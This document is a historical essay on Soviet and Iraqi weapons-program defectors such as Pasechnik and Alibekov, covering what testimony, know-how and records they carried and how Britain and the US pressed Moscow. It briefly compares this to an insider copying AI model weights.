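# Defectors who carried weapons program knowledge out of closed states, and whether one could carry AI model weights

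## What a weapons program defector can carry

Between 1989 and 1995, three senior insiders left secret weapons programs and told foreigners about them. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet research institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris in 1989, as Zilinskas (2006) recounts in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*. Kanatjan Alibekov moved to the United States in October 1992 and later wrote as Ken Alibek. He had been a deputy head of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that carried out much of the Soviet biological weapons program. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons industries, left Baghdad on 7 August 1995 and reached Amman the next day, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Jordan gave him asylum.

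All three came from closed states, which hide their weapons work from outsiders and restrict the travel and speech of the people who do it. They had mostly memory and skill to offer. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, kept in a file that anyone with suitable computers can run. The history of defectors is relevant to weights because a departing employee could copy that file, and a recipient could use the copy while knowing little about how the model was made.

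### Who counts as a defector

"Defector" is a political label from the years after the Second World War, according to Library Journal's review of *Defectors* (2023), a history by Erik Scott of the University of Kansas. The university's introduction to an interview with Scott, *Surveying defector policies with declassified documents*, defines defectors as people who leave their home countries to join an adversarial nation. That definition fits Pasechnik. It fits Kamel less well, because he went to Jordan and talked there to the head of a United Nations inspection body. To cover both men, a defector can be defined as a person who leaves a state against its will and makes what they know available to a rival state or an international body.

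An emigrant may also leave against the state's will, but a defector is also wanted by other states. The Harriman Institute at Columbia University, announcing a talk on *Defectors*, distinguishes defectors from other migrants because the states they had left pursued them while the United States and its allies eagerly sought them. According to Publishers Weekly's review of Scott's book, American officials encouraged several million displaced Soviet citizens to seek asylum in the United States, then took steps to admit only a select group. These were mostly people with military and science backgrounds, so officials were in effect selecting people for what they knew.

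AMU Edge, a publication of American Military University, distinguishes the "defector in fact", who leaves, from the "defector in place", who stays and passes on secrets. It observes that defectors who leave give up all further access, so their value falls with time. A defector in place can go back to the files when a new question comes up.

Sellers of secrets are harder to distinguish from defectors, because defectors also bargain. AMU Edge describes their information as a chip to trade for sanctuary. Motive doesn't separate the two groups either, since defectors' motives are "often extremely complicated and contradictory", as Scott says in the University of Kansas' *Book exposes complex motivations of defectors during Cold War* (2023). In practice, someone who trades secrets for a safe place to live depends on one protector from then on, while someone who sells them can stay at home and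 look for another buyer.

Klaus Fuchs is a useful test of these distinctions. A German-born physicist on the British and American atomic bomb projects, he passed secrets to the Soviet Union through the 1940s while keeping his job. He confessed in 1950, spent nine years in a British prison and moved to East Germany on his release in 1959. Fuchs was a spy in place, since he had delivered the secrets long before he moved, and Britain let him leave. Staying in his job meant he could report in instalments and his Soviet contacts could come back to him with questions.

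Abdul Qadeer Khan also falls outside the definition, in his case because he left an open country, as he was free to do, and returned to his own. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of the uranium enrichment company Urenco. He went home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the firms that made the parts. He later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea from Pakistan, as a seller, through a private network. His case is still relevant to what a person can carry, because Pakistan got both the drawings and a man who could read them.

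Alibekov is hard to classify as a defector, and he has denied, with some justification, that he was one. In a 2003 interview with The Independent, he described resigning his army commission and returning to Kazakhstan, his birthplace, in the hope of citizenship and work. Alexandrov (2021), in *Preventing the Threat of Biological Weapons*, adds that he had left Biopreparat and spent about half a year at a commercial bank before he went, and calls the move emigration, part of the brain drain that followed the Soviet collapse. He flew to America after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and he left from Kazakhstan, not Russia, according to CBS News.

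But Alibek himself twice spoke to Congress of "my defection in 1992", in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (1998) and *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999). *Biohazard* (1999), the memoir he wrote with Stephen Handelman, describes his flight with his family and his debriefing, the systematic questioning of a defector by the receiving government.

The disagreement is over whether a defector is someone who leaves against the state's will or someone who shares its secrets against its will. Alibekov looks like an emigrant under the first definition and a defector under the second. Russia had inherited the program and its secrets, and nothing suggests that Moscow agreed to let him describe them to the CIA. Zilinskas notes that Russian law makes revealing details of classified programs from before 1992 an offence punishable by prison. The second definition is better for tracing how weapons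 knowledge moves between states. Alexandrov partly accepts it, remarking that this was no ordinary emigration because Alibekov began talking to the CIA as soon as he arrived.

### The programs they left

The Soviet program broke a treaty that gave other countries almost no means of detecting a breach. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. *Biological Weapons Convention*, by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), summarises its terms. Article I bans members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological weapons. Article II requires them to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes, and Article III forbids helping anyone else to get them. None of the fifteen articles provides for inspections. A government that suspects a breach can consult the others or ask the United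 Nations Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union, one of the three depositaries that keep the treaty's official papers, could veto a Security Council investigation.

Members are still arguing about this. CBW Events, in *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), reported that a working group spent part of August 2026 on the wording of what future discussions of verification might cover. The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference will follow in 2027, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*.

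Around the time the Soviet Union signed the treaty, its leaders decided to expand their biological weapons program substantially. The Ministry of Defense kept its own laboratories, and Zilinskas writes that the leadership set up a second secret program inside Biopreparat, a large pharmaceutical research and production complex. Biopreparat's weapons institutes looked civilian but took their orders from the ministry's 15th Main Directorate.

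Soviet officials gave every secret activity a "legend", a cover story that explained it as peaceful or defensive. Work on a dangerous virus, for example, was described as vaccine development. A local official who grew curious about a Biopreparat institute would be told that its research was secret because it was for defence against biological attack. The lie was plausible because the Soviet Union did have a secret biological defence program, called Problem 5.

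Legends, or cover stories, also deceived the program's own staff. Most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know about the overall program or what their work was for, and people in one ministry rarely knew what another was doing. This limited what any defector could reveal. Alibek told Congress in 1999 that Biopreparat had more than half of the program's people and facilities, whereas Zilinskas calls the Ministry of Defense's share the larger and more important part. When Zilinskas wrote in 2006, nobody from the ministry had spoken truthfully about its share, and without such a witness it is hard to say who is right.

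Iraq was in almost the opposite position, since it had to accept inspectors after the Gulf War. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* made a formal ceasefire depend on Iraq's acceptance of its terms. Iraq had fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its prohibited weapons. It had to let outsiders destroy, remove or render harmless all its chemical and biological weapons, along with the related research sites and factories, and all its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, along with their related factories. It also had to give up any nuclear weapons work. The embargo on Iraqi exports would stay until the Council agreed that Iraq had done all this, which gave Iraq a strong reason to appear to have complied.

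The Council assigned the biological, chemical and missile programs to the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the nuclear program to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). With UNSCOM's help, the IAEA inspected the nuclear program and took custody of any material usable in a nuclear weapon. UNSCOM could add sites to the ones Iraq declared, including nuclear ones. Long-term monitoring was to follow the destruction.

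No one had these powers under the Biological Weapons Convention, which Iraq had signed but not ratified. To use them, the inspectors still had to know what to look for. They started from Iraq's own declarations, and UNSCOM explained in its 1995 report to the Council that monitoring required a full picture of the past programs: the level of technology Iraq had reached, its production methods, and how it bought what it could not make. A man who had run those programs would know most of this.

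### Testimony, know-how, records and working material

A weapons capability can travel in several forms, each of which can arrive without the others. Resolution 687 accounts for this in its paragraph on arms supplies, which separately bars states from sending Iraq the prohibited items, licensed technology for making them, and personnel who could train Iraqis or give technical support.

A defector can bring four kinds of things. Testimony is what the person says about a program, including that it exists, how big it is, where its sites are, who works there and what it is for. Know-how is the ability to do the work. Part of it is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and find it hard to write down. Records are the documents, blueprints, microfilm and disks that describe the work. Working material is anything that works for whoever holds it, such as a live culture, a weapon component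 or a file of model weights.

| | Can someone copy it? | Does it work without the person? | Can the recipient check it? | Does it go out of date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Yes, as a transcript | As a guide to where to look | Only against other evidence | Fast for sites and plans, hardly at all for past acts |
| Know-how | Slowly, by teaching | No | Through a fellow specialist, or by watching the work | Slowly, with disuse and as methods change |
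| Records | Yes | In part, for a skilled reader | Against other papers and physical traces | As instructions, yes; as evidence, hardly |
| Working material | Cultures and files, yes; a machined part, only by building another | Largely, given the right equipment | By testing it | Cultures can die; files last, but better ones overtake them |

Know-how differs from the other things a defector can carry in how it is copied. In his 1999 testimony, Alibek listed five ways a biological weapons capability could spread from Russia: scientists moving abroad, foreign scientists coming for training, companies selling expertise, sales of equipment, and published research. In three of the five, one person teaches or works for another. He added that, to the best of his knowledge, neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had exported weapons strains.

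Accounts differ on whether records are useful without their author. Records can certainly be taken without the author, and Zilinskas repeats a story that KGB officers broke into the office safe of a plague researcher in Rostov and took the scientist's handwritten notes. Alibek told Congress that the results of the Soviet research were available to anyone "for the cost of a translator", an extreme view of what a reader could do with them. An episode inside the Soviet program suggests that using such research is harder than that. An institute in Volgograd held a large collection of two animal pathogens that interested the weapons scientists, and it shared them with two Biopreparat institutes, along with methods of growing them. The collaboration lasted from 1983 to 1990, even though the specialists were all in one country and had the living organisms, the papers and the authors.

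Of the things a defector can carry, testimony is the hardest to check, and even an honest witness can be wrong. During the Second World War, German intelligence questioned Soviet prisoners and concluded that Mikrob, a plague institute it suspected of weapons work, was near Moscow. It was in Saratov, about 750 kilometres away. Records help because someone made them at the time for another purpose. After Iraq destroyed part of its arsenal on its own in 1991, UNSCOM could no longer count those weapons, so it pressed for the destruction orders and the field reports on how units carried them out.

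A government that complies with the Biological Weapons Convention has trouble testing a defector's know-how. The obvious test is to have the defector make a weapon, but Article I prohibits that, so the government has to rely on a conversation between the defector and someone who once did similar work. Working material is easier to judge because the government can check whether a culture grows or a model runs, though a test only covers what the tester thought to try.

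A defector's knowledge loses value, as AMU Edge describes, because the defector no longer has access, and testimony about the present loses the most. The state left behind knows who has gone and can guess what they knew, so it can move equipment or change a plan. But it cannot change what it did ten years earlier, which may be what matters for a treaty violation. A file of weights stays intact in storage, but its value to a thief or a rival government depends on how soon others have a better model.

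## Testimony that a program exists: Vladimir Pasechnik, 1989

British and American intelligence officers had suspected for years that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but they had no senior witness from inside the program until Vladimir Pasechnik reached England in 1989. Pasechnik had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes since the mid-1970s, and he gave them testimony about the program.

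### From Leningrad to the Paris embassy

Pasechnik studied physics and biology at the Leningrad Polytechnic Institute and began his career researching biological uses of polymers, according to his obituary in The Irish Times, *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*. In 1974 the defence ministry offered him his own laboratory, with an unlimited budget and permission to recruit 400 of the best scientists. The budget may not have been unlimited in practice, since Pasechnik described years of fighting officials for staff, equipment and buildings in his first interview, published in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993). His Institute of Especially Pure Biopreparations did not begin work in earnest until 1980.

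Pasechnik said nobody told him directly what the institute was for, and he worked it out from the top-secret papers that reached him. The institute stood in the middle of a city, so its staff used harmless vaccine strains in place of the dangerous organisms, which Biopreparat kept elsewhere. From 1983 to 1985 they studied tularaemia, an infection people can catch from rabbits. They then switched to plague on orders from Biopreparat's council.

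He also told Urban that he learned only after defecting that all this broke a treaty. The claim was convenient for him, but it is plausible. Other Biopreparat scientists have also claimed they did not know, according to lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2013), and when Pravda reported that the treaty had entered into force, it left out the article containing the ban.

Pasechnik knew more about the program than most of Biopreparat's staff because he sat on a scientific committee of institute heads and specialised in mass production, which the whole organisation needed. Newsweek's *Planning a Plague* reported both reasons in February 1993.

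Pasechnik began planning to defect in 1988 but had never had permission to travel abroad, according to The New York Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (2001). In 1989 he volunteered to complete a deal with a French maker of laboratory equipment, and the authorities let him go to Toulouse to sign the contracts as a reward for good work. In late October he called the British embassy in Paris instead. The Times' obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik*, adds that he had to evade his KGB minder. According to Zilinskas, British intelligence checked his identity and flew him to England within hours. In early 1993, Urban and Newsweek both wrote that he defected during a trip to Britain, but the later accounts are more detailed and agree on Paris.

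Pasechnik told Urban that he left because he felt "disgust" with the work and wanted to help stop it. The Times reported that his debriefing lasted many months, while Zilinskas wrote that it lasted several years in a safe house. Both could be right if intensive questioning gave way to occasional follow-up.

### What he added to the suspicions

Christopher Davis, who served on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff from 1987 to 1996, helped to debrief Pasechnik. In *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an interview with the American television series Frontline, he said that by the mid-to-late 1980s he and his colleagues firmly believed that the Soviet Union had a large, secret program. He said they had "quite a lot of the bones" and some of the flesh, but lacked detail about weapons.

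Their main evidence was a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, according to the University of Maryland slides, and Soviet diplomats answered that the Americans were harming the treaty and détente. *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a public booklet from the American Defense Intelligence Agency, set out the wider accusation. Newsweek reported that in 1986 the agency named an island in the Aral Sea as a test site, and that there was no diplomatic follow-up.

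Many academics were unconvinced, and Davis recalled the criticism with some irritation. But the critics had reason to doubt part of the case. The Reagan administration had also accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons, known as "yellow rain", for use in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. The Maryland slides, which present the research behind Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet biological weapons program* (2012), state that the Soviet program produced no such poisons. Because that accusation was doubtful, the US government needed better evidence for its next one.

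Pasechnik supplied much of it. He described a network of institutes across the Soviet Union that had worked continuously since the early 1970s. Urban reported that Biopreparat had 25,000 employees and a budget of 100 million roubles a year in the 1980s. Newsweek reported at least 18 research sites, six mothballed production plants and a large storage complex in Siberia. Davis estimated that the whole organisation had about 50 establishments. Some did legitimate civilian work as a front, and others made equipment so that the program could supply itself.

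Shortly after Pasechnik arrived, Davis and his superior received a message that described the program, or a large part of it, as strategic. That word struck Davis most, and his heart sank as he read it. Analysts had been arguing over whether any Soviet biological weapons were tactical, for use on a battlefield, or strategic, able to decide a whole war by striking the enemy's homeland. The program's emphasis on plague and smallpox suggested they were strategic, since both diseases spread from person to person and could keep killing long after an attack.

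Pasechnik's reasoning also supported this. He doubted that plague shells would be much use in battle, because the fighting could be over before anyone fell ill. He told Urban that a plague weapon used against a city of 100,000 people would kill about half of them.

"Strategic" describes the program's aims better than its finished weapons. The Maryland slides report no apparent battlefield munition, which supports Pasechnik, but they also describe the means of delivery as weak or lacking. Davis accepted in the Frontline interview that the Soviet Union could put living organisms on intercontinental missiles, but according to the slides, no such weapon existed. The slides also state that nobody outside Russia knows whom the defence ministry planned to attack, or how.

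None of these accounts mentions Pasechnik bringing documents or cultures. Britain got what he remembered, and The Irish Times explains that officials at first treated it with caution because few people in the West knew anything about him. But Newsweek reported that his information allowed American intelligence to track what Biopreparat was doing from then on.

### The démarche and the decision to conceal

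Davis said Britain brought in the United States "extremely early on". President George Bush therefore knew at least some of the story before he met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989, less than a month after the Berlin Wall fell, but he did not raise it. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, notes that the pressing issues at Malta included the future of Germany and Gorbachev's weakening position at home.

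Soviet officials, meanwhile, began preparing for questions. Records of their discussions survive in the papers of Vitaly Katayev. The Online Archive of California's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* describes him as a Central Committee staff member who later worked on defence and security for Gorbachev's presidential office. Hoffman obtained the papers and used them in his book *The Dead Hand*.

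A draft note of 19 December 1989 records a high-level decision to keep blaming the Sverdlovsk outbreak on natural causes, though it hints that the military site might have been responsible. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed a little more openness. It sent fifteen people a draft resolution to tell the West that the accident was under investigation and offer the Americans some exchange of information on biological weapons.

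Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected five days later. He denied that any accident had happened at the military site and argued that an exchange with the Americans would contradict all the Soviet Union's claims that it had never had biological weapons. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, backed down the next day and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, commented that Karpov had no right to disclose such information.

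Four months passed before the West formally raised the matter. According to Davis, Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had authorised a démarche, a formal diplomatic protest, by April 1990. The two countries' ambassadors in Moscow, Jack Matlock and Rodric Braithwaite, delivered it on 14 May, according to Hoffman. Newsweek placed the delivery in April and the Maryland slides on 15 May, but Hoffman's date fits the Soviet record best because the Kremlin's internal response followed on the 15th. The ambassadors told Alexander Bessmertnykh, the first deputy foreign minister, that they had information about a large, secret biological weapons program. According to the slides, they also made clear that they wanted to settle the matter quietly.

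At Gorbachev's request, Lev Zaikov responded on 15 May with a letter to Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Zaikov oversaw the military industries in the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee. He admitted to a program but gave a very selective history of it. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to the world.

Gorbachev had already known about the program for three years, however, though he may not have known the details. According to the Maryland slides, the Politburo had discussed biological weapons by November 1986 because negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty raised the prospect of foreign inspectors. It set a timetable for destroying the stocks and the machines for filling weapons, but the defence ministry and Biopreparat then won repeated extensions. Zilinskas adds that Gorbachev approved a secret decree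 in 1987 to scale the program back gradually.

Zaikov also told Gorbachev that the United States was doing the same thing. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that in the late 1960s American agencies ran a secret deception program, which falsely implied that the United States had a hidden biological weapons effort. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake", according to the same report. The Maryland slides trace the rediscovery of this episode to a remark Pasechnik made after he defected, which led to a CIA study of what the Soviets had believed. It is doubtful how much the deception mattered, because the historians found no mention of it in the Politburo papers available to them and none of their informants had heard of it.

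Shevardnadze's denials began two days after Zaikov's letter. The American secretary of state, James Baker, rode with him to Zagorsk, accompanied only by their interpreters, and handed him a short paper on what Washington knew. Shevardnadze answered that "he didn't think it could be so", but that he would check. Bush raised the matter privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June. According to Newsweek, Gorbachev conceded nothing and promised to question those in charge. But Zaikov had written to him more than two weeks earlier. A senior American official told the magazine that Gorbachev was also warned that the West would go public if it had to.

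Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in July. Officials met in Zaikov's office on 27 and 30 July to write the reply. The slides quote Karpov telling Kanatjan Alibekov, who had brought him Biopreparat's answer to the démarche, that "none of what is written here is true". Shevardnadze's talking points for Baker on 1 August included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs, Shevardnadze alluded to the episode as an unpleasant story he did not intend to tell, and added that lying is always unproductive.

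### Four sites in January 1991

After long negotiations, a small British and American team that included Davis flew to the Soviet Union in January 1991. They spent two weeks visiting four supposedly civilian institutes, one in Leningrad, two south of Moscow and one at Koltsovo in Siberia. The Soviets had plenty of warning, and Alibekov, then still at Biopreparat, had helped to prepare the sites. Davis told Frontline that officials had been working on cover stories for years, in case inspections were ever added to the Biological Weapons Convention.

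The hosts made long speeches that used up the visitors' time. They allowed no video and insisted on taking any photographs themselves. Edward Lacey, who led the American side, reported seeing "a lot of empty labs" and women washing beakers, but few senior scientists.

At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the team came to a large six-sided steel chamber. The lights did not work, and the hosts said that the bulb was missing or the switch broken. When a colleague passed Davis a small torch, a Soviet official grabbed it and let go only after some minutes of persuasion through an interpreter. The hosts apparently thought the torch was a secret device for taking samples. By its light, Davis saw that the inside of the steel door was heavily dented, and he asked how the dents had got there if nobody had set off explosives in the chamber. The hosts replied that workmen had hammered the door because it fitted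 badly.

Scientists at Koltsovo mentioned cloning DNA from a variant of the smallpox virus but denied having the virus itself. When Davis's group pressed them, the tour stopped for an hour or more while staff called around for instructions. Davis believes that the site produced and tested smallpox as a weapon, and said that others later confirmed this.

Pasechnik's testimony greatly changed how the visitors understood what they saw. He had told the British that his own institute had an explosive chamber, so a dented door at Obolensk had an obvious explanation. Without his account, they would have seen a clean, expensive microbiology institute with odd guards and evasive managers. But Davis had spent months with Pasechnik and arrived convinced, so his recollection that the place felt "ominous" is weak evidence. Test chambers can also serve defensive research, which the treaty allows. The dents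 and the hosts' difficulty in explaining them were stronger evidence. The team went home more suspicious than before, but without an admission or a weapon to show anyone.

### Yeltsin's admission and the three-way agreement

Gorbachev stalled through the first half of 1991. An American source told Newsweek that in September, after the failed coup against Gorbachev, Thatcher's successor John Major said to him, "We've got the goods on you!" Gorbachev still denied that his country was producing biological weapons. According to the magazine, he decided a few weeks later to end the program, and then lost power.

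Meanwhile, the Soviet side had asked for visits in return. Just before Christmas 1991, a mixed group of officials and scientists toured the old American weapons sites, including Pine Bluff in Arkansas. They found buildings converted to other uses and equipment rusting or ripped out, and their hosts described the former program in great detail. Davis thinks this persuaded some of the visitors. He assumes others told the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, that the Americans could have it all running again within months, a claim Davis calls nonsense.

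Yeltsin was the first leader in Moscow to admit anything about the program. Early in 1992, on his way to the United States, he told officials in Britain that the program had continued and that he would try to close it. On 1 February he told Bush that some of his own experts had done everything possible to keep the truth from him, and added, "I outsmarted them." In April he signed a decree banning the work. Russian diplomats later confirmed in a declaration to the United Nations that offensive research had gone on in Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo, and claimed that all of it had stopped on the day of the decree.

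London and Washington didn't believe that last part. On 24 August 1992 the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and the American secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, wrote privately to the Russian foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev. They feared that parts of the program were continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge, including work towards industrial production of plague that resisted many antibiotics. Pasechnik could not have been the source of this claim. He told Urban that the experiments on resistant plague had not succeeded by the time he left, and his knowledge was nearly three years old by the time of the letter. Newer witnesses had come forward, among them a second defector from his institute, according to the Maryland slides.

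Their information forced a meeting in Moscow in September 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States signed a statement in which Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty and that experimental production had continued until March 1992. Russia also promised access to the defence ministry's own laboratories, which no outsider had seen. Teams made visits under this agreement between 1992 and 1994, and their findings confirmed what the British and Americans already believed.

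The defence ministry's laboratories stayed closed. The agreement gave each side the right to visit the others' sites, which diplomats called reciprocity and Britain had resisted in earlier talks. From late 1993 Russian negotiators used this right to demand access to American military medical laboratories overseas. They also wanted the parties to agree on detailed "rules of the road" and lists of definitions before anyone visited a military site, claiming that the lack of such rules had led to the earlier false accusations. When the Russian Foreign Ministry's negotiators did agree to something, the defence ministry and the Military Industrial Commission reversed it. By 1996 Yeltsin was telling President Bill Clinton not to bother him about the subject any more.

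Yeltsin may never have had the power to do what he promised. He told the British and Americans that he would soon dismiss four officials closely tied to the weapons programs, including Yuri Kalinin, the general in charge of Biopreparat, but he dismissed none of them. Grigory Berdennikov, a deputy foreign minister, admitted to Urban that his ministry did not know what Biopreparat was doing. "When we speak to those people they say 'no'," he said. "So what can we do?" The Maryland slides conclude that Yeltsin was either never serious or completely incompetent.

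### Private pressure or public accusation

The British and American governments had chosen from the start to press Moscow in private, and the record of a conversation between Thatcher and Gorbachev shows why. They met in the Kremlin on 8 June 1990, three and a half weeks after the démarche. Thatcher's officials had prepared a two-page briefing on biological weapons for the trip, and the catalogue entry for the meeting in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union* (2016) lists the weapons among the subjects discussed, but most of the talk was about Germany and NATO. Thatcher told Gorbachev that she believed passionately in what he was trying to achieve and that he would have her "full support both privately and publicly", according to her private secretary's letter that day, *Prime Minister's Meeting with President Gorbachev in the Kremlin* (Powell, 1990).

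Western leaders needed Gorbachev in 1990. They were negotiating with him over German reunification and cuts to conventional forces and long-range nuclear weapons, while Soviet hardliners were gaining power at his expense. A senior American official complained to Newsweek about having to conclude a nuclear treaty with a government that was lying at the highest level. But a public scandal might have helped Yazov and the KGB more than it hurt them. After 1991, Western leaders protected Yeltsin for the same reason. Davis, who says he has a reputation as a sceptic and Cold War warrior, supported the offer to deal with the matter without pillorying the Russians.

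There was also little reason to expect public accusation to work, because the United States had tried it over Sverdlovsk for a decade and received denials. The private approach led to site visits within eight months of the démarche and a Russian admission within two years, although the collapse of the Soviet Union probably contributed more to the admission than diplomacy did.

However, the program outlasted the pressure, and advanced research continued. The Soviet Union did destroy its stocks and remove its filling machines between 1989 and 1991, but it was following a timetable the Politburo had set before Pasechnik left, so the démarche deserves limited credit. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that Britain and the United States never obtained clear evidence that Gorbachev had ended the program. Keeping the pressure private also suited the people who ran the program, because they had to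 deceive only a few foreign officials and, at times, their own president. William Kucewicz, a journalist who had written about Soviet genetic engineering for weapons in 1984, suggested in a letter to the biologist Matthew Meselson that the West could have prevented some dangerous research by being "more ardent", though no one could know how much (Kucewicz 1993).

Publicity probably achieved less than Pasechnik hoped. He and the press made the story public in January 1993, and Russian cooperation still faded over the following year. This only partly tests the effect of publicity, because the governments stayed discreet. Hansard's *HC Deb 27 January 1993 vol 217 c701W* (1993) records that the minister Douglas Hogg, asked in Parliament to publish the letter from Hurd and Eagleburger, replied that the exchanges were confidential and that there were no plans to publish them. Hansard's *HC Deb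 01 February 1993 vol 218 c33W* (1993) shows that five days later another minister called it premature to judge whether the Russian program had ended. The governments' silence is easy to defend for 1990, when Gorbachev had a great deal to give, but harder to defend from 1994, when Russia was blocking access to the military sites and little cooperation was left to protect.

### His name and his later life

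Pasechnik stayed anonymous for a little over three years. Urban named him in The Spectator on 23 January 1993, noting that the British press had never mentioned him before, and also interviewed him for the BBC programme Newsnight. Newsweek named him on 1 February, and Kucewicz cited all three reports in a letter that March. Zilinskas dates Pasechnik's first public identification to a British newspaper in 1994, which is a year too late.

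In Britain, Pasechnik returned to laboratory work, spending ten years at the Department of Health's Centre for Applied Microbiology Research in Wiltshire, and his wife and children were eventually able to join him. He then founded Regma Biotechnologies to develop alternatives to conventional antibiotics, starting with a treatment for tuberculosis. In the autumn of 2001, when Britain was worried about bioterrorism, he offered the government his research on anthrax. He died a few weeks later, on 21 November, aged 64.

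## Know-how in one person's head: Kanatjan Alibekov, 1992

Kanatjan Alibekov, who reached the United States in October 1992, had helped to run all of Biopreparat's institutes, while Pasechnik had run one. Before that, he had spent years developing weapons himself. He could describe the program, as Pasechnik had done for the British, and he also knew how to do much of the work.

### From army doctor to first deputy chief

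Alibekov, a Kazakh, trained as a physician in Siberia. The Soviet government recruited him when he graduated, and he earned a doctorate in microbiology while rising through the army, according to the Los Angeles Times investigation *Selling the threat of bioterrorism*. He worked at a series of secret provincial laboratories. In 1983, aged 32, he took command of the Stepnogorsk plant in Kazakhstan with orders to develop a new anthrax weapon, as he recalled in NOVA's *Interviews with Biowarriors* (2001).

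He moved to Biopreparat's Moscow headquarters in 1987 and became its first deputy chief the next year, at 38. Many of his former bosses now took orders from him and resented it. Alibek and Handelman write in their memoir that he was a colonel but never wore his uniform, and that he carried two internal passports, one identifying him as a civilian.

A meeting in 1988 illustrates what Alibekov knew and what he didn't. A general asked him to help three staff officers plan how to arm long-range missiles with disease agents. Alibekov worked out on a notepad how long the plants would need to make enough anthrax. The officers did not tell him which cities they meant to hit, he did not ask, and he never saw them again. He was describing a plan, so his story can be true even though, as the University of Maryland slides state, no such missile weapon existed.

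The best-known figures for the size of the program come from Alibek, who told Congress in 1999 that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities. He put the whole Soviet effort at more than 60,000 people, involved "to varying degrees" in research, development and production. Urban's figure for Biopreparat alone was lower than Alibek's but of the same order. In *Man versus microbe*, an interview with Alibek for The Independent, Connor (2003) reports that Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication of smallpox, spoke of perhaps 60,000 scientists. However, Alibek's total had included production workers and people who were only partly involved.

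### The American tour and the way out

Alibekov arrived at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the old centre of the American program, on 11 December 1991 with the Soviet delegation that toured the former weapons sites. He expected to find a hidden program. Soviet military intelligence had shown the group surveillance photographs that supposedly proved there was one.

Alibekov's experience helped him work out what the buildings were used for. At Dugway, a test site in Utah, the layout resembled part of Stepnogorsk, which alarmed him. But he saw no animals or cages, and the doors were rusty. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, he picked up a notebook from a dusty floor whose entries dated from 1973. A military member of the delegation stopped the bus to climb a water tower, convinced it was something else. By then Alibekov believed the Americans. He told Connor that he realised he had spent 17 years doing what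 he should not have done.

Biopreparat's head, Yuri Kalinin, needed the opposite conclusion. According to the memoir, he and a colleague attached a summary to the delegation's report, claiming the visit had proved that an American weapons program existed. Alibekov had left the army on 13 January 1992, and now resigned from Biopreparat too. Kalinin called him a traitor.

He then represented a Kazakh bank in Moscow and came to believe that someone was tapping his telephones. In June 1992 Kazakhstan's defence ministry invited him to what he hoped was a job in military medicine. Instead, officials showed him a draft agreement to run Stepnogorsk jointly with Biopreparat, and offered him a general's rank if he would command a new "medical-biological directorate". He refused, citing the Biological Weapons Convention, and suspected that Kalinin was behind the offer. He is the only source for this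 account. If it is accurate, at least one new government wanted his know-how before the Americans had any of it.

A friend in the KGB then let slip that the authorities would never allow him to leave with his family. Through a businesswoman he knew in New York, Alibekov contacted Lisa Bronson, a Pentagon official who had escorted the delegation. The Americans replied that he could work as a paid consultant on biological defence. When he visited New York in September, they wanted him to stay and send for his family later, but he would not leave without them. He told the KGB he was taking a holiday in Almaty. The family flew there, returned to Moscow late at night and left from the main international airport the next morning. He has kept the remaining details secret to protect officials in several countries who helped.

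This first-hand account is much more detailed than the CBS News report that he left from Kazakhstan. It also strengthens the case for calling him a defector, because it shows him leaving against the state's will.

### William Patrick's questions

Alibekov, who now called himself Alibek, drove to an office building in Virginia nearly every weekday morning for a year to answer questions from officials of the intelligence agencies and the departments of State, Defense and Agriculture. They asked how much of the Soviet stockpile was gone and which plants had closed. When he began to speculate, a defence analyst told him, "We're only interested in what you know."

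Those questions were mostly about events he had witnessed, and few drew on his skill. They made sense for a government that wanted to know whether Russia was keeping the promises it had made that September. About two months into the debriefing, the government brought in William Patrick, who had led weapons development at Fort Detrick until President Nixon ended the program in 1969. Patrick had since worked on defence and become a consultant.

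According to NOVA, Patrick's escorts circled the Washington ring road several times in case anyone was following them. Patrick handed Alibek a business card with a skull and crossbones. Alibek could not read English, but he laughed, because nobody in Moscow could have carried a card that advertised such work. He still wasn't sure that the American program had ended. He used the conversation to find out whether Patrick was a real weapons specialist, and he could soon tell.

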